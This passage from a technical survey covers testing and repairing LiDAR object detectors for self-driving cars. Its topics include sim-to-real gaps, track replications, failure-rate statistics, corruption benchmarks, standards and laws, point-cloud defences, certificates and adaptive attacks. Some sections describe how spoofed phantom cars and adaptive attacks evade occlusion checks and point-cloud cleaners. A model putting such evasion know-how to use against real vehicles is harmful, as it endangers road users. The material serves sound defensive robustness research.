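**Noise.** Real range measurements vary slightly from pulse to pulse. When Huch and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres along each simulated beam, the detector trained on those scans scored 41.6% on real data instead of 38.2%, closing about a quarter of the gap. Cheng and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.2 in their noisy CARLA scenarios. If the unit is metres, that is ten times as large, which may partly explain why even a plain sphere did so much damage there.

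**Lost returns.** The real scans had an average of 219 points on each target car, compared with 251 in simulation, so about 13% of the expected points were missing. Deleting 20% of the simulated points at random made the training results slightly worse. One likely reason is that real losses aren't random. Huch and colleagues found few points on the wheels, where dark tyres reflect little light and the beams strike some surfaces at a shallow angle. An adversarial object could lose points on its steep sides in the same way, so a real scan of it would differ from the one used in the search.

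The intensity of a lidar return, meaning its strength, depends on the material and angle of the surface, and *LiDARsim* (2020) criticises simulators whose simplified physics leaves these out. Huch and colleagues' simulator calculated intensity, but they trained their detectors without the values, which they hadn't validated. Cheng and colleagues warn that intensity varies so much between sensors that detectors trained on different datasets may learn inconsistent patterns. A test that leaves out intensity may give the wrong result for a detector that relies on it.

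**Motion during a scan.** A rotating sensor takes a tenth of a second to complete one turn. If two cars approach each other at 15 metres per second each, the gap between them closes by 3 metres in that time. An oncoming car 2 metres wide and 20 metres away fills about 6 degrees of the view, so the beams cross it in under 2 milliseconds and the motion distorts its shape by only about 5 centimetres. The change in its position is a bigger problem, because it can move up to 3 metres after the turn begins. A simulator that fires every beam at the same instant reproduces neither effect.

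These differences matter more in some tests than in others. According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, practitioners judge whether a simulator is realistic enough by what they are using it for. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a planner handles a cut-in may be unsuitable for testing perception. The practitioners also reported that evidence from simulation doesn't always transfer reliably to vehicles on the road.

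### How often simulated failures recur

The clearest evidence comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing*, in which researchers repeated simulated tests on a track in California. In the scenario, a car running Apollo turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The researchers chose seven tests from the simulation and ran them 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

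| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was a useful guide here. If it had no predictive value, there would be less than a 1% chance that the tests it labelled unsafe would account for at least five of the six unsafe runs, although repeated runs of one test aren't fully independent. In one of those five runs, the car hit the dummy. Not all the others were near-collisions, because the limit is measured from the car's centre. The side of the car is less than a metre from that point, so a pedestrian beside the car can be within the limit and still be more than a metre away from it.

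The simulation was much less accurate about the details. In one test, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in the first track run. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Part of this variation may have come from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy when a countdown ended.

Perception caused only one of the six unsafe runs. In that run, which had the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers attributed four of the other runs to the planner, which switched between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The study shows that a whole driving system's failures in simulation can recur on a track, but it provides little evidence about adversarial failures of a LiDAR detector. It also left out a second group of simulated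 failures that was harder to reproduce with the available equipment.

Track tests are expensive. Eight people spent half a day setting up this scenario and another half-day completing about 25 runs. Smaller vehicles are cheaper, and *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that some failures of a scaled-down car appeared only in real-world conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran 10,782 simulated scenarios and a limited set of tests with a physical vehicle. Perception got worse in the physical tests, as the simulations had suggested.

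Few studies measure whether a test gives the same final verdict in simulation and on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which 132 made a direct or matched comparison. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight gave a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Most of the evidence is about how similar the scans, detection scores or driving are, and similarity in these does not guarantee that a test that fails in simulation will also fail on the road.

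Checking a failure in a second simulator takes fewer resources. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises tests with the same outcome in two simulators, because these results are probably more reliable. This should filter out many failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator. But if neither simulator models lost returns, both can produce a failure that a real sensor would not reproduce.

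### Finding the scene in real data

Testers can also use recorded driving data to check a failure without any new driving. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) start with a Scenic program that describes the failing scene, such as a car 4 to 10 metres ahead and outside a junction. Their algorithm searches the labels of a real dataset for scenes that the program could have generated. The tester then runs the detector on the matching scans or images to see whether it fails there too.

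The matching algorithm searched 700 labelled nuScenes images for scenes that fit five descriptions. It found every image human participants had identified, plus some they had missed. For one description, it also returned eight wrong matches because the dataset's labels were wrong, for example placing a pedestrian in a junction instead of on the pavement. These tests measured the quality of the matching, not how often simulated failures recur.

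A match can also lack the cause of the failure, because the algorithm ignores any property that the dataset doesn't label. In the VerifAI test, the network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange. If a dataset had no colour labels, the search would return cones in front of cars of any colour, and the network might detect nearly all of the cones.

One of the five descriptions had no match among the 700 images, but the scene may still be possible. If the images were a random sample of driving, the scene could make up about 0.4% of it, which is common enough for a busy vehicle to encounter regularly.

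### From failing settings to failures on the road

Even if every failure is real, the share of tested settings that fail isn't the chance of failure on the road. In the pedestrian scenario, 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers drew the pedestrian's starting delay, walking distance and hesitation time uniformly from ranges they chose, so the 2% depends on those choices as well as on the car.

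To estimate a road rate, a tester has to weight each setting by how often it occurs. Suppose a detector has trouble with cars parked at an angle to the road. The tester divides the angles into four equal groups, runs the same number of tests in each, and then counts the angles of 10,000 parked cars in the area where the vehicle will drive. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Angle to the road | Tests failed (%) | Cars out of 10,000 | Expected misses |
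|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22.5° | 1 | 9,500 | 95 |
| 22.5–45° | 9 | 300 | 27 |
| 45–67.5° | 40 | 150 | 60 |
| 67.5–90° | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The detector fails 25% of the tests but would miss only 207 of the 10,000 cars, or about 2%. A search for the worst angles might give a failure rate of 50% or more for the same detector. Nearly half of the expected misses come from the group with the lowest failure rate, because it contains so many cars. Working only on the worst angles would leave most of the misses unfixed.

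The estimate depends on the location. In a district with more perpendicular parking, there might be 200 cars in the last group and 9,350 in the first, and the detector would then miss about 280. The estimate is also a rate of missed cars, not of crashes.

This weighting suits natural hazards but not deliberate attacks, which should be judged by how likely someone is to try them and how reliably they work.

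### When a test finds no failures

Random testing can set an upper limit on the failure rate even if nothing goes wrong. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure. This is why Lambertenghi and colleagues say that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a system's rate of fatal accidents is comparable to that of human drivers.

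The limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled, so 300 trials in dry weather set no limit for rain. The limit also assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 successive scans of one parked car are closer to a single trial.

An adversarial search that finds nothing in 300 attempts doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Each attempt depends on the earlier ones, and all 300 may fall in a small region around the starting point. The search method may also be poor, like the gradient attack on SECOND that did less damage than the same attack in reverse. A failed search is more convincing if the same method finds failures in a system with a known weakness, but it still doesn't give a failure rate.

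### Benchmarks of everyday corruption

Corruption benchmarks measure performance under ordinary disturbances such as bad weather, sensor noise and misaligned sensors. Song and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which Dong and colleagues (2023) applied 27 kinds of corruption to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo data to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. A detector's robustness score is its average precision over all corruption types and five levels of severity. The benchmarks also include the relative drop from the score on clean data, calculated the same way as Cheng and colleagues' attack success rate.

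*Robo3D*, also from 2023, covers eight kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, wet ground and missing laser beams. Song and colleagues describe a larger, LiDAR-only test with 25 kinds of corruption at six levels of severity. Applying these to 7,481 scenes produces more than 1.1 million scans.

An average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose one detector loses 10% of its precision under each of 27 corruptions, while another loses all of its precision in fog and none under the other 26. The second detector's average loss is only 3.7%, so it looks more robust even though it fails completely in fog. The average also gives every corruption equal weight, however rare it is, so it doesn't measure how often a detector would fail on the road. Testers also can't directly compare the averages of camera and LiDAR detectors, because Dong and colleagues used different sets of corruptions for them.

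Worst-case tests and corruption tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same design choice. Song and colleagues found that detectors combining cameras and LiDAR were the most robust to corruption. But in the test of coloured rooftop objects on XENITH, adding a camera made the detector easier to attack. Both results can be right, because a camera helps when the LiDAR data is poor but also gives an attacker another input to manipulate.

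### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken but the system can't handle the situation. It calls for developers to identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system under them, and look for unknown hazardous scenarios. A search over natural scenes fits this purpose well. The standard excludes cyberattacks, so it covers a low sun or awkward roof cargo but not a laser aimed at the sensor.

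ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for a reasoned argument that an AI component is safe enough, with evidence from its data, testing and later operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation to support their safety case. They must show that the simulation is valid for each scenario, including by comparing its results with physical tests. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, planned for adoption in mid-2026, centres on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use.

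Cheng and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a reason to test physical attacks. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, which includes addressing adversarial examples where appropriate. But Article 2 excludes vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. For systems that Article 15 covers directly, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

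## Repairing the system and testing it again

Engineers can try to repair a confirmed failure in several places. Software can clean the point cloud before the network processes it, retraining can change the network, and a separate check can reject detections that make no physical sense. Some methods average many of the network's outputs to obtain a mathematical guarantee. Most published repairs protect classifiers of single objects, so their results provide little evidence about detectors on the road. A repair can also make a network less accurate on unaltered data, so each robustness figure should be reported with that accuracy.

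### Cleaning the input

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point it calculates dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest points, and deletes the point if

dᵢ > μ + α · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. Common settings are k = 2 and α = 1.1. If the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation 0.01, SOR deletes every point with an average distance above 0.041. This removes a lone spike but keeps a point that has slid a short way along the surface.

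A single threshold suits an evenly sampled shape better than a road scan. Points on distant cars are further apart, so SOR could delete them and leave an attack on a nearby car untouched.

DUP-Net runs SOR, then uses a second network to add points where they look sparse. IF-Defense, a slower method, estimates the object's surface and moves the points back onto it. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with its own cleaner, also called APC, and with two forms of adversarial training. Each cell gives the percentage of objects classified correctly, first on clean data and then on average under attack. There were eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on ScanObjectNN, a collection of real scans.

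| Defence | PointNet, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PointNet, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 / 6.0 | 90.1 / 14.6 | 80.4 / 9.4 |
| SOR | 86.3 / 65.8 | 87.5 / 69.6 | 79.7 / 69.4 |
| DUP-Net | 85.5 / 72.3 | 54.2 / 42.2 | 79.1 / 71.6 |
| IF-Defense | 84.8 / 80.6 | 86.9 / 81.4 | 43.3 / 42.2 |
| Adversarial training, one attack | 85.9 / 76.1 | 88.8 / 77.6 | 79.3 / 72.9 |
| Adversarial training, three attacks | 86.6 / 80.1 | 88.2 / 76.7 | 79.1 / 70.3 |
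| APC | 86.6 / 84.7 | 87.4 / 83.4 | 80.6 / 76.1 |

DUP-Net helps PointNet but cuts DGCNN's accuracy on clean shapes from 90.1% to 54.2%, perhaps because DGCNN relies on links between neighbouring points and the points DUP-Net adds change those links. IF-Defense does well on the complete, computer-made shapes in ModelNet40 but nearly halves PointNet's accuracy on real scans, which have gaps and noise, so a tester who used only ModelNet40 would miss the drop.

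Speed also matters because a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second leaves 0.1 seconds to process the whole scene. DUP-Net took 0.3 seconds per object, and IF-Defense took 3.2 seconds.

**Diffusion purification** adds random noise to the point cloud, then uses a network trained on clean shapes to remove the noise step by step, in the hope of removing the attack with it. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases details of the object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion defence called PointDP on PointNet in *3D-ANC*. It raised accuracy from 8.1% to 72.2% under GeoA3, an attack that preserves local curvature, but only from 41.9% to 51.9% under HiT-ADV, which hides larger deformations in complex parts of the surface.

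Li and colleagues built the PWAVEP filter to remove fine jitter. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and splits the coordinates into components, called wavelets, that describe the shape around each point at different scales. It then scores each point by how strongly its fine-scale components affect the classifier's loss and how far it is from its neighbours. PWAVEP deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and, for the next 9%, removes the fine-scale component that affects the loss most.

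PWAVEP needs no training and lowers accuracy on clean data by about 1%. The table gives the average accuracy under five attacks on ModelNet40, calculated from Li and colleagues' results. They wrote their own version of Ada3Diff because its official code was unavailable. Ada3Diff is a diffusion method that adjusts the noise to the estimated damage.

| Defence | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| SOR | 66.0 | 65.4 |
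| Ada3Diff | 63.9 | 78.0 |
| Simple filter that removes all fine detail | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| PWAVEP | 76.6 | 79.1 |

Much of the gain over SOR comes from filtering in general, since the simple filter does nearly as well on DGCNN. PWAVEP's results also suggest that smooth deformations can evade it. In seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, its accuracy was lowest under HiT-ADV, which bends whole regions more smoothly than the other attacks. This fits the earlier objection that a smooth deformation might not produce jitter.

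The method also needs gradients from the classifier. When Li and colleagues estimated the gradients from the classifier's outputs instead, accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points on average and by up to 19 points on PointNet++.

In **APC**, Jung and colleagues train a small network to predict a correction for every point. Trained on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, the network learns to move the attacked points back towards the clean shape and to restore the features the classifier extracts from that shape. At run time, SOR cleans the cloud, then APC adds its corrections in about 0.002 seconds.

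Versions of APC trained on one kind of attack did better on that attack than on others, averaging 86.2% versus 74.8% on ModelNet40. The final version trains on three attacks. With PointNet on ModelNet40, it averaged 85.3% on the eight attacks left out of training, so what it learned did generalize beyond those three.

Jung and colleagues also report that APC transfers to other classifiers and consistently beats the other cleaners on them. In their results, however, APC trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN gave PointNet an accuracy of 77.2%, below the 80.6% that IF-Defense achieved without retraining.

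### Changing the training

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. For each batch of objects, an inner search finds harmful changes δ within a budget, and the training step then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the error on the changed objects:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Many versions of adversarial training also include the clean objects, so that the network stays accurate on them. In *Beyond Defenses*, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) give clean and adversarial objects equal weight and run 20 attack steps per batch. On ModelNet40, this raised DGCNN's average accuracy under eight attacks from 45.6% to 66.0%, with no loss on clean data. PointNet's average rose less, from 37.9% to 44.2%. By their timings, adversarial training takes roughly four to five times as long as ordinary training.

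Adversarial training is known to be weak against attacks unlike the ones used in training. In Jung and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained PointNet scored 76.2% against AdvPC, which uses an auto-encoder to improve transfer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one scored 4.9%. The two groups trained on different attacks and used different attack settings, so neither figure applies to adversarial training in general.

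**Training on found failures.** An engineer can also add the objects or viewpoints that caused failures in a search to the training data. For example, if the detector misses a car with a couch on its roof, the engineer can add cars with couches at many angles, each with a correct box around the car. This repair suits natural hazards because the new examples resemble things that occur on the road. It requires another round of training, and adding too many rare cases may reduce accuracy on common ones.

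The network may also memorise the particular objects it is retrained on. Alcorn and colleagues, who had tested classifiers on unusual poses, retrained AlexNet with renderings of their 3D models. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from almost 100% to about 7%, but it was still about 89% on objects of the same classes that were left out of training.

**Regularisation.** Several methods from 2025 and 2026 make the network less sensitive in general instead of training it on attacked clouds. Alonso and colleagues' method, MAPR, gives the network 17 extra numbers per point that describe local curvature and how the points spread around it. During training, MAPR also makes a slightly rotated and jittered copy X′ of each object X and penalises

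D(f(X), f(X′)) / (‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + ε)

D measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ, Φ is the set of extra numbers, and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the prediction changes a lot but the shape hardly changes.

Huang and colleagues' method, 3D-ANC, changes the classifier's last layer to give each class a direction in feature space and keep all the directions equally far apart. With 40 classes, the angle between any two is about 91.5°. Training pulls each object's features towards its own class and away from the most similar wrong class, so an attack should have to move the features further to change the label.

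The third method, MRPD, transfers knowledge from three teacher networks to a student network. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use an image network that processes depth images of the object, a text network and a stronger point-cloud network as teachers. The student learns from a teacher's features only when the correct class is among that teacher's top predictions. Only a small set of trained numbers, called prompts, remains at run time, so the teachers add no delay.

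Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the repair, in percent. The groups used different attacks, so the rows don't rank the methods.

| Method | Network and data | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPR | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 91.3 → 90.2 | 42.6 → 69.9 |
| MAPR | PointNet++, ScanObjectNN | 79.5 → 74.6 | 23.3 → 37.5 |
| 3D-ANC | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 88.9 → 90.9 | 27.2 → 80.9 |
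| 3D-ANC | PointNet, ShapeNet | 78.6 → 74.1 | 25.6 → 67.7 |
| MRPD | Gu and colleagues' model, ModelNet40 | 71.0 → 90.5 | 21.1 → 72.6 |
| MRPD | Gu and colleagues' model, ScanObjectNN | 52.7 → 78.8 | 10.0 → 67.4 |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On ScanObjectNN, MAPR raised DGCNN's average accuracy over all attacks, but lowered its accuracy from 32.1% to 7.5% against an attack that added 100 points. 3D-ANC scored at least 69.9% against each of the five attacks included in DGCNN's ModelNet40 average, but only 28.4% against SI-Adv, which preserves the object's shape.

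MRPD's baseline is also weak. The original model correctly classified only 71.0% of clean ModelNet40 shapes, and adversarial training raised this to 90.0%. Part of MRPD's gain under attack therefore comes from a better classifier rather than extra resistance. On ScanObjectNN, MRPD was more accurate than adversarial training under attack (67.4% versus 64.2%) but less accurate on clean data (78.8% versus 83.5%).

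### Checking that a detection makes physical sense

A solid car blocks the laser. If many pulses pass through a detected box and return from the road or a wall behind it, the box is probably empty. Sun and colleagues used this to defend against spoofing in 2020, in the same study that showed detectors ignore occlusion. Their method, CARLO, checks each box for free space inside it and returns from behind it. Suppose 300 pulses point towards a detected car. If a spoofer has placed 140 false points and the other 160 pulses return from behind the box, more than half have passed through the "car".

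CARLO reduced the spoofing success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. Sun and colleagues also built a detector that uses a view from the sensor's position, where occlusion is easier to recognise. The detector reduced the rate to about 2.3%.

Those results apply to attackers who can inject only a limited number of points. Later equipment can inject thousands, enough to cover most of a phantom's visible side and replace the returns that would have exposed it. A physical adversarial object passes the check because it really blocks the laser. The check also examines only the boxes that the detector outputs, so it can't recover a car that the detector missed.

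A tracker can ignore a car until the detector has reported it in several scans. At ten scans a second, waiting for three matching detections adds 0.2 seconds after the first and removes phantom cars that last only one or two scans, but longer attacks still succeed. The detector itself can also take several scans as input, though this doesn't check that they agree. In the ATLAS benchmark, attacks hid fewer real cars from detectors that used several scans, but those detectors accepted more phantoms.

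**Agreement between sensors.** An engineer who uses separate LiDAR and camera detectors has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each detector misses 5% of cars and reports a false car in 1% of empty places, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Cars missed (%) | False cars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a car if either sensor reports it | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Accept a car only if both report it | 9.75 | 0.01 |

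Under the first rule, an attacker can cause false braking by fooling either sensor. Under the second, hiding the car from one sensor also hides it from the planner. An object designed to fool both sensors makes their errors coincide, so the 0.25% figure no longer holds.

Many fusion systems, including the one that the coloured rooftop objects fooled, merge the sensors' features inside one network, so they have no separate outputs to compare. A system that detects a disagreement also needs a safe response, such as slowing down, for when it can't tell which sensor is wrong.

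### Certificates

The defences so far have been tested only by experiment, so a stronger attack may still defeat them. A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) provides such a certificate for changed, added and deleted points. It classifies many small random samples of the object's points and returns the most common label.

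A few changed points can affect only the samples that contain them. If an attacker changes r of n points and each sample contains k, the share of samples without a changed point is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The attacker can at worst take away 1 − q from the winning class's share of the vote, p_A, and add the same amount to the runner-up's, p_B. The label is therefore safe if p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q).

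Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, each sample has 16, and the top two classes get vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The prediction is then guaranteed if q, the chance that a sample contains no changed points, exceeds 0.6. That is true for up to 31 changed points, wherever the attacker moves them. This limit is close to the size of a real attack, since the sparse attack SCP had to change an average of 34 points to fool an undefended PointNet.

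*3DeformRS* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for rotations and other deformations. It applies small random deformations to the object, classifies each version and takes the most common label. For rotation about one axis, with angles drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the certified angle is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1 radian and the two class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then

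R = 0.05 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.128 radian, or 7.3°

No rotation smaller than 7.3° about that axis can change the label. The formula works because rotations about the same axis add, so the attacker's rotation only shifts the centre of the random angles. A larger σ could certify a wider range, but the classifier would have to recognise the object at more extreme angles, which might lower p_A.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the system has to estimate them. If 90 of 100 random rotations give the same label, the 95% lower limit for p_A is about 0.836, and the certified angle shrinks to about 5.6°. Jung and colleagues note that such methods need between 100 and 10,000 runs of the network. At the 62 scans per second reported for PointPillars, 100 runs would take 1.6 seconds, longer than the safe delay of 1.42 seconds in the stopping example. Newer hardware could shorten this time, but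 thousands of runs per scan would still require a lot of computation.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it was right to begin with. For a detector, several other things remain uncovered:

- A detector outputs a list of boxes. A guarantee about one label doesn't cover a missed car, an extra box, or an error in position or heading.
- Sampling 16 points works for a single object, but 16 points from a scan of 100,000 would usually include none from a particular car.
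- A spoofer who injects 1,000 points is far outside a limit of 31.
- The rotation certificate covers turning the recorded points, not turning the car and scanning it again.

### Attacking the repaired system

Most of the attacks in the cleaning tests target the original classifier, and the defence then cleans the result. A real attacker who knew about the cleaner would include it in the search. If C is the cleaner, f the classifier's margin loss and D the size of the change, the adaptive attack minimises

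f(C(x′)) + λ · D(x, x′)

so it looks for a change that still works after cleaning. Jung and colleagues describe untargeted white-box attacks as the upper limit of attack strength, but an attack that uses only the classifier's gradients and ignores the cleaner falls short of that limit.

Some cleaners block gradients. SOR does this because it either keeps or deletes each point, but the attack can treat the list of kept points as fixed for one step and then run SOR again. If a defence is random, the attack can average the loss over several runs. APC is an ordinary neural network, so gradients can pass through it. Against PWAVEP, a tester could limit the attack to smooth deformations or spread it over more than the 10% of points that PWAVEP alters. With MAPR, the attack has to recalculate the 17 extra numbers whenever it moves a point.

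An attacker with even partial knowledge of a defence can defeat it. The nearest-neighbour attack keeps altered points close together so that statistical outlier removal (SOR) won't delete them. In Jung and colleagues' tests, DGCNN with SOR reached 87.8% accuracy under Xiang and colleagues' shift attack, almost the same as on clean data, but 31.7% under the nearest-neighbour attack.

DUP-Net failed even more clearly. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, it raised PointNet's accuracy against the same shift attack from 0% to 84.8%. But in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Sun and colleagues had already designed attacks specifically for DUP-Net and another leading defence, and these succeeded 100% of the time. The high score therefore showed only that the shift attack wasn't designed to get past DUP-Net's cleaning.

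An adaptive attack can also fail because the tester built it badly. More attack steps should normally reduce accuracy further. On an undefended PointNet, Alonso and colleagues found 62.8% accuracy after a one-step attack and 14.4% after the multi-step version. If extra steps or a much larger budget make no difference, or if an attack made on another network works better, the search has probably got stuck. A tester should then try new starting points and a method that needs no gradients before concluding that the defence works.

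Some attacks are too weak to test a defence. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, undefended PointNet++ still scored 84.4% when the attack added points, compared with 89.1% on clean shapes. A defence has almost nothing to repair in this case, but the high score still raises its average across attacks.

The same principle applies to repairs in a driving system. After an engineer adds an occlusion check, a spoofing search should reward phantoms that pass it. After retraining the network on difficult viewpoints, the engineer should restart the search over the full range of angles, because retesting the old failing views shows only whether the network has learned them.

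### Keeping some failures out of training

Before retraining, the tester should set aside some of the failures for testing, holding out whole objects, streets and attack methods. Alcorn and colleagues did this with their 3D models. A random split makes the test too easy when many of the failures come from one search. If 100 failing scans show the same couch on the same car, training on 80 and testing on the other 20 mostly measures whether the network has memorized the couch.

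For example, a search might find 200 failures involving ten kinds of roof cargo. The engineer could train on seven kinds and keep three for the test. If the miss rate falls from 60% to 5% on the seven training kinds but only to 50% on the other three, the repair has barely generalised. The test should also include cars with plain roofs and ordinary cargo, to show whether the detector has got worse at common cases or started to report cars that aren't there.

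The held-out failures are a fair test of a repair only if nobody has used them to choose it. If an engineer tries 20 versions of a detector and keeps the one that does best on the three held-out kinds of failure, that choice fits the detector to those kinds, and the final test needs new ones. Engineers also have to run the repaired detector through the closed-loop test again, because retraining the cow detector didn't prevent the crash.

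A repair should be accepted only if it makes failures rarer, both on the held-out cases and in a new search designed with knowledge of the defence, without unacceptably reducing performance on ordinary driving data.
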